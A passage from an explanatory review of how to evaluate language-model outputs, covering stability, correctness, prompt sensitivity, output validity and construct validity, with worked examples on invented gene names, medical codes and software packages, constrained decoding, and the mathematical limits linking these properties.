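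Even when repeated runs give identical answers, a rewording that changes the answer may have only a tiny effect on the model's probabilities. If two genes have almost equal probability, a paraphrase or even an extra space can reverse their order, which changes the answer at a temperature of 0. Sampling both wordings repeatedly at a higher temperature would show the biologist that the two genes are nearly tied under either wording.

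## Validity: whether the answer is admissible, and whether the test measures what it claims

An answer lacks output validity if it would be wrong under any wording of the question, such as a gene that isn't in the biologist's table. Two genes that swap places after a rewording don't have this problem, because the table lists both. Construct validity is a property of the test, and a test has it if its scores support the claims that researchers base on them.

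### Four levels of output validity

Suppose the biologist's software expects the answer in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The answer must have one field, called "genes", containing a list of 20 names. An output can fail at any of four levels.

| Level | An output that fails | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The output parses | The list has no closing bracket | A program that reads JSON |
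| It fits the schema | "genes" holds one long piece of text instead of a list | The schema, which specifies the fields and their types |
| Everything it names exists | One identifier belongs to no known gene | An official list of genes |
| Everything it names is in the supplied data | TP53 is a real gene but isn't among the 127 | The biologist's table |

None of these four checks requires knowing the right answer, so a laboratory can run them on every output, even for a question that nobody has answered yet. Passing them is little evidence that an answer is correct, because 20 genes drawn at random from the table would also pass. An output with good content can also fail, for example if it lists the right 20 genes but omits the closing bracket.

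The first two checks are mechanical. The other two depend on a list of what exists or is permitted, and such a list can be incomplete, out of date or meant for a different purpose.

### Invented medical codes

SNOMED CT is an international catalogue of medical concepts, each with a numeric code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on labelling the medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries with these codes. When the models had to produce the codes from memory, between 18.7% and 54.5% of the distinct codes were invalid, depending on the model and the set-up. An invalid code breaks the catalogue's numbering rules, so it could never exist.

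Nearly all of these invalid codes, more than 99% in most set-ups, had the wrong last digit, which is a check digit that a fixed rule computes from the other digits. The paper's conclusion gives the share of non-existent codes that break the numbering rules as about a third, but its tables show 96% or more in every set-up without retrieval. A program could therefore reject almost all the invented codes without having the catalogue.

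If the models had chosen digits at random, about one in ten invented codes would have had the right check digit, but fewer did. The check-digit rule catches every change to a single digit, so many of the invented codes may be real codes with one digit wrong, though Born and colleagues did not test this.

The range of 18.7% to 54.5% comes from counting each distinct code once, which makes the problem look larger than it would in a hospital's records. If a model writes one real code 90 times and ten invented codes once each, 10% of the codes it writes are invented, but 10 of its 11 distinct codes are. Counting every occurrence, Born and colleagues found that 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes did not exist.

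Other codes existed, but not in the right list. Around 4% of the distinct codes had been retired from the catalogue. Claude Opus 4.6 used some codes from the UK's National Health Service and others from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, it gave 787-2, which is a correct LOINC code. It also gave MCV the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. A check against SNOMED CT rejects both codes, although only the tumour code would mislead a doctor who looked it up.

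Born and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a search returned the five catalogue entries with names most similar to each phrase and the model chose one. This almost eliminated invented codes, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models. But if the search missed the right entry, the model could only choose a valid code that was wrong. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 44–61% in the comparable set-up without retrieval to 19–23%. Agreement between the model and the reference on which text each code applied to improved, but only to 12–15%.

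These correctness scores call for some caution because the researchers work for a company whose software relabelled the reference, and they acknowledge that this favours their own program. The counts of invented codes depend only on the official catalogue, so they don't have this weakness.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, pieces of published code that they install by name. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks in four languages. They checked each name against the public registries as of 4 March 2026. The share of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model. Larger models usually have lower rates. Djire and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the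 rate for commercial models was at least 5.2%.

The list of permitted names affects these rates. Earlier evaluations checked Python names only against PyPI, the public registry. Modules such as "math" and "json" come with Python and aren't in PyPI, so those evaluations counted correct recommendations of them as inventions. In one comparison by Djire and colleagues, adding the built-in modules to the list lowered the rate from 28.4% to 19.0%.

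A check against a live package registry can also be too permissive. Anyone can publish a package, so an attacker can collect the names that models tend to invent, register them and upload malicious code. The check then accepts those names because they exist. Checking against a list of vetted packages is safer.

A valid package name isn't necessarily useful. For each task, Djire and colleagues took the package they had used to write it and the nine with the most similar descriptions. On average, only about 15% of the recommended packages were among these ten. This measure is rough, since a package with a different description may also do the job. A model could get a good validity score by recommending nothing, so they give an empty answer a usefulness of zero.

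### How constrained decoding works

A check after the fact can reject an invented name but can't supply a better one. Constrained decoding stops the model from producing the name at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, applied it to Python packages, with 706,618 permitted names from PyPI. Their program works in five steps:

1. Before any prompt arrives, it compiles the permitted names into a structure that shows which characters can follow any given beginning of a name.
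2. It monitors the model's output and does nothing until the model writes an installation command, such as "pip install".
3. From then on, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual, and the program checks whether adding each token would leave the beginning of at least one permitted name.
4. If a token fails this check, the program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly 0. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise so that they again add up to 1.
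5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats. The name can end only where the text so far is a complete permitted name.

In tests on five open models, the share of invented packages fell to zero, from between 3.3% and 8.4%, and answers took 7% to 28% longer. The constraint guarantees the zero if the list is right. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the packages suited the task. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, stayed exactly the same, but those problems ask for short functions and give little reason to install anything, so the constraint would rarely have applied.

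The fourth step can replace one wrong name with another. Suppose the biologist's table contains TP63 and TP73 but not TP53, a much-studied cancer gene. After writing "TP", the model gives the next token a probability of 90% for "53", 6% for "63" and 4% for "73". The constraint removes "53", which raises the other two to 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0, the model now returns TP63 every time, and nothing in the output shows that its first choice, TP53, was missing from the table.

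### What the constraint repairs

Constrained decoding works well when a model has the right content in the wrong form. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks, such as extracting the details from a receipt. Between 11 and 14 of each model's outputs fitted the schema without the constraint, and all of them did with it. Two models had written the prices on the receipt as text where the schema called for numbers, and the constraint fixed this.

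The constraint did not prevent other errors. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single request. Another model requested both and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

The constraint can also make the answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models of at most 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in another the software enforced a schema. The table shows the results as percentages.

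| Output | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |
| Invalid | 38.5 | 0.0 |

The share of outputs that were both usable and right hardly changed, but the constraint turned failures that a format check would have caught into well-formed wrong answers. Some of the invalid outputs had contained the right answer in broken JSON, and if those outputs count as correct, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

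One likely reason is that a schema with room only for the final answer doesn't let the model work through the problem first. In a smaller comparison, Ray let models solve the problem freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards. They got 40.7% right, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. But one of the three models in the main test, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the constraint, because its JSON had been so poor without it.

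Ray's clearest example is a calendar task in which one model had to turn 200 requests into meeting entries. Every output was valid with or without schema enforcement, but enforcing the schema cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry, which was valid because the schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards as a duration. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, which suggests a specific problem with this model and schema more than a general loss of ability. Checking that the duration appeared in the request, a test at the fourth level of validity, would have caught the 180-minute meeting.

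Somewhat larger models can lose accuracy too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used 200 GSM8K maths problems to compare asking for JSON with enforcing it. Enforcement lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. Both models are still small by current standards, and neither study shows whether the effect persists in the largest ones.

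Verma also tested tool calls, the structured requests through which a model asks software to run a function. Enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3 8B's calls with a valid format by 15.5 percentage points, from 84.5% to 100%. The share with the right function and arguments rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.0% to 57.5%. If the calls that were already valid did not change, about a third of the repaired calls were right (5.5/15.5), compared with 62% of the calls that needed no repair (52.0/84.5). The share of calls that were valid but wrong rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. Two other models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't change their accuracy.

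### Why evaluators should report valid but wrong answers

Software can detect an invalid answer, then reject it and try again or pass the case to a person. In Riasat's experiment, the invented genes revealed Claude's failure. If the software had restricted Claude to the 127 genes in the table, Claude would have returned 20 real ones, and a researcher would have had less reason to suspect a fault.

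The validity rate can therefore improve while the output becomes more dangerous. In Ray's main test, it rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the chance that a valid answer was correct fell from 20% (12.0/61.5) to 11%. Ray recommends separately tracking the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. Calculating this share requires reference answers, so a laboratory can't get it from its logs and has to check a sample of outputs.

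Some design choices keep more errors visible. The permitted answers can include "none of these", because a model whose schema requires 20 genes will list 20 even if no gene in the table qualifies. This helps only if the model uses that option when it should, and in Verma's tests Mistral 7B called a function in 54% of the cases where none was suitable. The software that applies a constraint can also record how much probability the constraint removed. In the TP53 example it removed 90%, which would be a good reason for a person to check that answer.

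### How published benchmarks support their claims

Enforced formats also affect what a test measures. Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.2% of the school mathematics problems when the software enforced the format, and 80.5% of the same problems when it did not. The lower score is a correct count of right answers, but it is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability, so the test has low construct validity for the claim that the model is poor at school mathematics.

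The idea of checking whether a test measures what it claims comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks. A benchmark uses a task and a scoring rule to represent a phenomenon. GSM8K, for example, uses exact matches on school word problems to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Either the task or the scoring rule can fail to represent the phenomenon well. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators, the questions will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score won't show that a model can handle harder ones.

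Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts examined how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define the phenomenon they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers that give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
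| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Papers that use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Papers with at least some tasks that require a structured format, such as JSON | 21.1% |

Nearly half of the papers therefore gave no evidence that their scores support their claims. The rest did not necessarily show that theirs do, because the reviewers recorded only whether a paper offered evidence, which could be just an argument that the tasks are realistic. The 16.0% figure matters for comparisons between models because readers can't tell a real difference from chance without an estimate of uncertainty.

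The percentages have some measurement error. Two reviewers examined 46 of the papers, and their mean kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.524. Counting papers that run a statistical test is fairly objective, but deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgment. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

To deal with the format problem, Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can follow the format, and letting them retry when they get the format wrong. A benchmark can then report one score for mathematics and another for writing valid JSON.

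### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied a case in which a good score can hide a more serious error. They asked models to write programs that predict risk for use in decisions about child welfare, health care and job training. In the child-welfare task, a hotline worker receives a report about a child and decides whether to open an investigation. The worker needs to know how likely the child is to be reported again if nobody investigates.

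Past records don't show this directly, because investigations and services may have helped some of the children. Let X be what the worker knows about a child, Y whether another report followed, and T whether there was an investigation (1 for yes, 0 for no). A program trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions:

E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) · E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) · E[Y | X, T = 0]

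Suppose that among children with a certain history, workers investigated 80%, of whom 10% were reported again. Of the 20% they did not investigate, 40% were reported again. The program would estimate the risk at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, but the risk without an investigation is 40% if the two groups are otherwise comparable. So the program would rate these children as low-risk because past investigations had greatly reduced their risk. It would also look accurate when tested on further records, since those reflect the same past decisions.

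The simplest correction is to train the program only on children whom nobody investigated. This works if X includes everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and if some children of every kind went without an investigation. Zhang and Coston accepted this method and two others that rest on similar assumptions. They collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models. The table gives the percentage of programs that estimated the right quantity.

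| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six tested in August 2026 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| None | Five newer ones | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How decisions affect outcomes | Six tested in August 2026 | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| How decisions affect outcomes | Five newer ones | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Target, assumption and method | Six tested in August 2026 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
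| Target, assumption and method | Five newer ones | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models evidently could apply the correction, since they needed only a plain description of the situation to do so. When they weren't given one, they often described the problem but left it uncorrected in the code. This happened in 57% of the child-welfare responses, 40% of those on health care and 14% of those on job training. The job-training data are well known in research on this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on those data because they had seen that research during training.

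These responses may not all be errors. The prompt without guidance asked for a prediction of the recorded outcome, and the programs predicted it. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses that described the problem without correcting it, the model also warned that its program did not estimate the risk if there were no investigation. That is a reasonable reply to an ambiguous request. But the warning helps only if someone acts on it, and analysts often defer to the model. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which researchers gave AI agents arbitrary preferences about how to set up an analysis. Expert analysts working with the agents followed those preferences in 86% of choices.

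When given no guidance, the six older models chose the wrong target in all 180 health-care responses, so repeating the prompt would not have exposed the problem. Even a program with the corrected target could mislead, because the health-care data record the cost of each patient's care, which is an imperfect measure of how ill the patient was. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used algorithm that predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

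### Whether construct validity is a fifth property

One view is that construct validity belongs on the list with stability, correctness, prompt sensitivity and output validity, because researchers can gather separate evidence for it and express some of that evidence in numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) does this with the scores of many models on many tasks. If several tasks measure the same ability, models that do well on one of them should tend to do well on the others. But larger models do better on almost everything, so an "ability" extracted from the scores may be little more than a measure of model size. Kearns separates ability from size, and the resulting estimates of ability predict scores on new tasks better than those of an earlier method that did not. Another argument for including construct validity is that evaluators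 tend to skip what isn't on the list, as nearly half of the benchmark papers did.

The other view is that construct validity is a condition for interpreting the other four scores. It can't be scored for an output, or even for a test on its own, because it depends on the claim being made from the score. Gemini's score on P6, for example, supports a claim about matching a DESeq2 ranking but not one about finding real genes. The condition applies to each of the four scores separately, and two measurements failed it. Riasat's comparison of P7a and P7b was meant to measure prompt sensitivity but changed the task. The invented-package rate that counted "json" partly measured gaps in a registry.

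The same test can suit one model and not another. Verma's maths problems with enforced JSON are a fair test of Qwen3 8B, which lost 1.2 points, but a poor one of Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25.3. Construct validity is still not a fact about the models, because the difference is in how well each score supports a claim about mathematics. Kearns's estimates likewise help to show what a set of benchmarks measures.

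The second view fits the evidence better. It also avoids adding a fifth column to the table of results, which would wrongly imply that high scores in the other four could make up for a low one there. If a score doesn't support the claim, a higher score doesn't support it either. The first view is still right that construct validity needs its own evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to find and test another explanation of the score. For Gemini's P6 score, that would mean shuffling the rows of the table. If the model had only copied the first 20, its score would fall to about 0.08, the level of chance.

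## What each property implies about the others

The four properties are distinct but not independent. A model that returns the correct 20 genes in every run is also perfectly stable, because every run produces the same list. High correctness guarantees a minimum level of stability, agreement between equivalent prompts and output validity, but none of those three, however high, guarantees any level of correctness.

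### Correctness and stability

Let T be the reference list, and let A and B be the lists from two runs. If a gene is in only one of A and B, say A, then either it belongs to T and B missed it, or it doesn't and A wrongly included it. Either way, one list is wrong about that gene, so the number of genes on which A and B differ can't be more than their combined number of errors.

A similar rule holds for the Jaccard index. If 1 − J is the distance between two lists, going from A to B by way of T is never shorter than going directly. This is the triangle inequality:

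1 − J(A, B) ≤ [1 − J(A, T)] + [1 − J(B, T)]

It needs its own proof because each distance has a different denominator. Kosub gives two short ones, and *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) cites a proof from 1971. Rearranging the terms gives

J(A, B) ≥ J(A, T) + J(B, T) − 1

Every run appears in the same number of pairs, so averaging over all pairs of runs of one prompt gives

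mean stability ≥ 2 × mean correctness − 1

A model with a mean correctness of 0.9 must have a stability of at least 0.8. At a correctness of 0.5 or below, the minimum is zero or less, so it doesn't rule out any stability value.

The limit is more useful for bounding correctness from stability, because a laboratory can measure stability without a reference. Mean correctness can be at most (1 + stability)/2. If the biologist's ten lists have a stability of 0.6, their mean correctness is at most 0.8, whatever the right genes turn out to be.

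Some pairs of lists reach the limit exactly. Suppose list A consists of ten of the 20 reference genes and list B consists of the other ten. Each has a correctness of 0.5, and they share no genes. If every list must have 20 genes, the minimum Jaccard index is slightly higher than the general limit. For example, two lists that each have 18 genes right have a correctness of 0.82 and must share at least 16 genes, so their Jaccard index is at least 16/24 = 0.67, compared with a general limit of 0.64.

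A lack of stability does not cap correctness when both are measured with the overlap coefficient. The two ten-gene lists each have a perfect overlap coefficient of 1.00 with the reference and 0 with each other.

For single answers, a stronger limit holds if the runs are independent. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of models that read charts, shows that the probability of two runs agreeing is at least the square of the most common answer's share. That share is at least as large as the correct answer's, so if a model is right in 70% of runs, two runs agree at least 49% of the time. The triangle inequality guarantees only 40%.

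An agent's accuracy restricts its consistency score but doesn't determine it, so the two are independent only in a weak sense. Some evaluators call consistency independent of accuracy, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes all twelve of its metrics for AI agents this way. To calculate one of these, a measure of consistency, evaluators run each task several times, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task scores 0.64, and no agent with 90% accuracy overall can score lower. With 50% accuracy, the score can be anything from 0, if every task succeeds half the time, to 1, if half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail.

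An agent with 10% accuracy also scores at least 0.64, because the metric treats any two failures as the same outcome. Stability measured on the answers themselves has no such minimum, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time.

### Correctness and rewording

If A and B come from two equivalent prompts instead of two runs of one prompt, the same inequality limits prompt sensitivity:

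agreement between prompts ≥ correctness under one + correctness under the other − 1

If a model scores 0.9 under the original wording and 0.8 under a paraphrase, the agreement between its two sets of answers must be at least 0.7. So if many answers change after a rewording, correctness is low under at least one of the wordings.

This holds only if both prompts have the same reference. Gemini's lists for P7a and P7b had an agreement of 0.08. If the prompts had asked for the same thing, its two correctness scores could have added up to at most 1.08, so Gemini would have been badly wrong on at least one prompt. But P7b asked for a different ranking, so it needs a reference of its own, U. The triangle inequality then limits how well one unchanged list A can do on both prompts:

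J(A, T) + J(A, U) ≤ 1 + J(T, U)

Suppose the two correct lists have 20 genes each and share 3, so J(T, U) is 0.08. Claude returned the same list for both prompts, so its two correctness scores could also add up to at most 1.08. At least one of its answers must therefore be wrong if the correct lists differ this much. Gemini changed its answer, so at least one of its answers must be wrong if the two prompts ask the same thing.

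The same reasoning applies if a run of the paraphrased prompt replaces T, so stability must be at least twice the agreement between prompts, minus 1. If individual runs of two wordings have an agreement of 0.95, each wording must have a stability of at least 0.90. But a stable model can still be sensitive to wording. Riasat notes that the answers to P7a and P7b could differ even though each prompt gave highly stable lists.

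### Correctness and output validity

An invented gene can't be in the reference, provided that the reference contains only permitted genes. The number of correct genes in A is then at most the number of permitted ones, and A and T together contain at least as many genes as A alone. This gives

J(A, T) ≤ permitted genes in A / all genes in A

If 5 of 20 returned genes are invented, correctness can be at most 0.75. If the reference also has 20 genes, the maximum falls to 0.60, because at most 15 genes can match and the two lists then contain 25 different genes (15/25).

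If none of the 20 identifiers is in the table, correctness must be 0. Claude's correctness score of 0 on such a list adds no information beyond its validity score, so the two scores should not count as separate failures.

The limit fails if the list of permitted items is incomplete. For example, under the registry that omitted Python's built-in "json" module, a model could recommend the right module and get a validity score of 0.

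### A program that is always wrong and passes every other test

A program could ignore its input and always print the same 20 genes, chosen from the 107 of the 127 genes in the biologist's table that are not in the reference. It would score 1.00 for stability, agreement between equivalent prompts and output validity, but 0 for correctness.

This example shows that none of the limits holds in reverse. Replacing the program's 20 wrong genes with right ones, one at a time, would raise its correctness from 0 to 1.00 while the other three scores stayed at 1.00. All three scores are therefore the same for a useless list as for a perfect one. Real models can also be consistently wrong. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Llama 3 had a reliability of 0.973 but was wrong in every run on 906 of 2,000 questions.

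### Which combinations are possible

The table covers runs of two equivalent prompts with one reference. "Yes" means a perfect score across all runs of both prompts, and "any" means the entry makes no difference.

| Stable | Same answer after rewording | All items permitted | Correct | Possible? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The right list every time |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The same wrong list of permitted genes every time |
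| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | The same list every time, with invented genes in it |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | A fixed list of permitted genes for each wording, at least one of them wrong |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A fixed list for each wording, at least one with invented genes |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Permitted genes, but a list that changes between runs |
| No | No | No | No | Yes | A list that changes between runs and sometimes contains invented genes |
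| No | Any | Any | Yes | Excluded | Runs that all match the reference must match each other |
| Any | No | Any | Yes | Excluded | If both wordings always give the reference list, they give the same list |
| Any | Any | No | Yes | Excluded | An invented gene makes a list incorrect |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | Excluded | If every run of one wording matches every run of the other, all runs are the same |

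Only seven of the 16 combinations of the four properties are possible, and the model is correct in only one of them. A model gets a "No" under "Correct" whether it names one wrong gene in a single run or 20 wrong genes in every run, so two models with the same profile can differ greatly in usefulness.

The exclusions weaken quickly as scores fall below 1.00. A correctness of 0.9 under both wordings allows a stability of 0.8, an agreement of 0.8 and one invented gene in ten. The exclusions also require a correctness score for both wordings, because a model that is right in every run of the original prompt can still change its answer after a paraphrase.

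### What a failed or passed check proves

If the list of permitted items is complete, any output containing an item not on it has an error. Checking against the list also identifies the faulty item, which makes it the most informative of the checks that need no reference.

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance that Argentina will win the World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, one or both forecasts are wrong.

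Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling doesn't affect who should win, so the program's evaluation shouldn't change. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. The researchers could find these errors without knowing the correct evaluation of any position.

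The argument assumes that a single correct answer exists. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that disagreement may instead mean that the test has no valid answer key. If two genes are tied for 20th place in the biologist's ranking, two lists that differ only in which tied gene they include are both acceptable. A laboratory can therefore treat disagreement as evidence of an error only after establishing that the answers are incompatible.

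Passing a check proves much less. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that when two experts agree completely, their agreement rules out no possible score, so both could be wrong on every question. But agreement does limit how a model can be wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban's result implies that if two runs agree 81% of the time, at least 81% of runs must give the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the model is repeating one mistake rather than making scattered ones.

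### The square-root bound in psychology

Psychologists have long used a limit that resembles the one between correctness and stability. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true values. A criterion is whatever the test should predict, such as later performance in a job. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the formula for the correlation between a test X and a criterion Y, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

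r(X, Y) = r(true X, true Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Neither the correlation between the true values nor the reliability of Y can exceed 1. The observed correlation therefore can't exceed the square root of the reliability of X. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with any criterion can be at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63. The maxim that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, which Lin also repeats, is too strict if taken literally, since 0.63 is more than 0.40.

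An unreliable reference also limits the correlation that scores can reach. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of only 0.093 for a set of human ratings averaged by occupation. Even error-free scores for the occupations could correlate with those averages at no more than about √0.093 ≈ 0.30. The paper describes this limit as dependent on assumptions, not universal.

As with the Jaccard limit, low consistency caps the possible agreement with a standard, but high consistency does not guarantee agreement. Lin compares a perfectly repeatable but uninformative test to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found something similar when language models scored essays. At a temperature of 0, the cheaper models had a dependability (a measure closely related to reliability) of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single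 run. But on three of four essay sets, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters, for example 0.85 against 0.63 on one set. Averaging more runs would have made the estimate of each model's score more precise without removing its bias.

Correlation is a weaker standard than correctness. If a model scores every essay one point below the reference score, its scores correlate perfectly with the reference scores even though all of them are wrong.

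### Two results that seem to contradict the bound

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that a language-model judge's score on either of two measures does not limit its score on the other. Their judges decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The first measure, invariance, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't affect them, such as a change of format. The second, which corresponds to responsiveness, is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that should affect them, such as turning "may improve" into "improves".

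For any two probabilities, the proof constructs a judge that keeps its verdict with the first probability after a neutral edit and changes it with the second after a meaningful edit. The definitions therefore allow every combination of the two probabilities. Some combinations may not occur in practice, because such a judge would need information about which kind of edit produced the text.

A judge that tosses a coin between two verdicts scores 0.5 on both invariance and responsiveness, although its reliability is zero and its verdicts don't correlate with the truth. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret responsiveness only when invariance is high. The coin-tossing judge's scores are compatible with both the Jaccard limits and the square-root bound, because neither invariance nor responsiveness compares a verdict with the right one.

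High correctness sets a minimum for both invariance and responsiveness. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the original texts and 95% of the edited ones. It is then right about both texts in at least 90% of pairs. When both verdicts are right, they match if the edit was neutral and differ if it was meaningful, so invariance and responsiveness are both at least 0.90.

Across seven judges, Chen and colleagues measured an average invariance of 0.945 and an average responsiveness of 0.319. Human annotators had confirmed the meaningful edits. If the annotators were right, the judges gave at least one wrong verdict in 68.1% of the pairs with these edits, so their average accuracy on those pairs was at most about 66%. One could not have inferred this limit from the high invariance.

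*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) provides a second apparent contradiction. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten facts, and Zhu analysed the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts. The KR-20 coefficient, a standard estimate of reliability, was 0.5223. By the square-root bound, the judge's total scores should correlate with the correct totals at no more than 0.72, but the actual correlation was 0.921.

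This happens because KR-20 treats the ten facts as a sample from a larger set that the checklist could have used. It therefore counts chance variation in which listed facts an answer mentions as error. The judge's total and the correct total use the same ten facts, so they share that variation, but the square-root bound assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to the criterion. The error-free verdicts had almost the same KR-20 as the judge's, 0.5231, even though they match the truth by construction.

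Like the intraclass correlation, KR-20 depends heavily on the items, which here are the answers the judge receives. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% got a coefficient of 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Repeating the runs avoids the problem with the ten facts but doesn't measure accuracy either. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores in two rounds, for a coefficient of 1.000, and Zhu notes that a judge of any quality would get this result.

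## Why the four are confused, and when agreement is evidence of correctness

Riasat writes that people often confuse stability, correctness, prompt sensitivity and output validity in informal evaluations. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but the confusion has four plausible causes: agreement is easy to measure, repeated answers look like confidence, a single headline score hides the differences, and researchers use the same words for different properties. The most common mistake is to treat agreement as correctness, which is tempting because the two often occur together.

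### Agreement is cheap to measure

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had AI agents answer questions by searching for and combining several texts. Mehta put the cost of three runs, enough for a rough check of stability, at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, whereas a reference answer may take hours of expert work or months in a laboratory. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) note in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* that consistency checks are attractive because they need no answer key.

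Stability takes little effort to measure, which explains why people measure it but not why they would mistake it for correctness. Checking that 20 genes are in a table takes even less effort, and few biologists would conclude from it that these are the right 20. Effort was not an obstacle to measuring correctness in Riasat's experiment either, because DESeq2 had already produced a reference. It matters most when there is no reference. Agreement may then be the only number anyone has, and it is easy to treat it as a measure of correctness.

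### Repeated answers look like confidence

Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, imagines a doctor who gets the same wrong diagnosis from a model however the question is worded and decides that the model "must be confident". Riasat also suggests that apparent consistency encourages trust. Neither tested this on people, so it remains a reasonable guess.

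The doctor's reasoning would be sound if the answers were independent. If ten doctors examine a patient separately and agree, they are probably right, because their mistakes would usually differ. Running one model ten times is more like asking the same doctor ten times. Every run uses the same weights, so a misconception in them can affect every answer.

Agreement between runs is still a better sign of a model's uncertainty than the model's own confidence ratings. Mehta compared how well the two predict which answers are wrong, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Agreement between five runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, while the models' confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55.

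### One headline score hides the rest

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked ten systems whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. In one comparison, the request included either that statement alone or all 17 statements in the benchmark. Qwen 3.5 4B gave 68 correct answers out of 90 both times, but nine of its answers changed. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they paraphrased questions.

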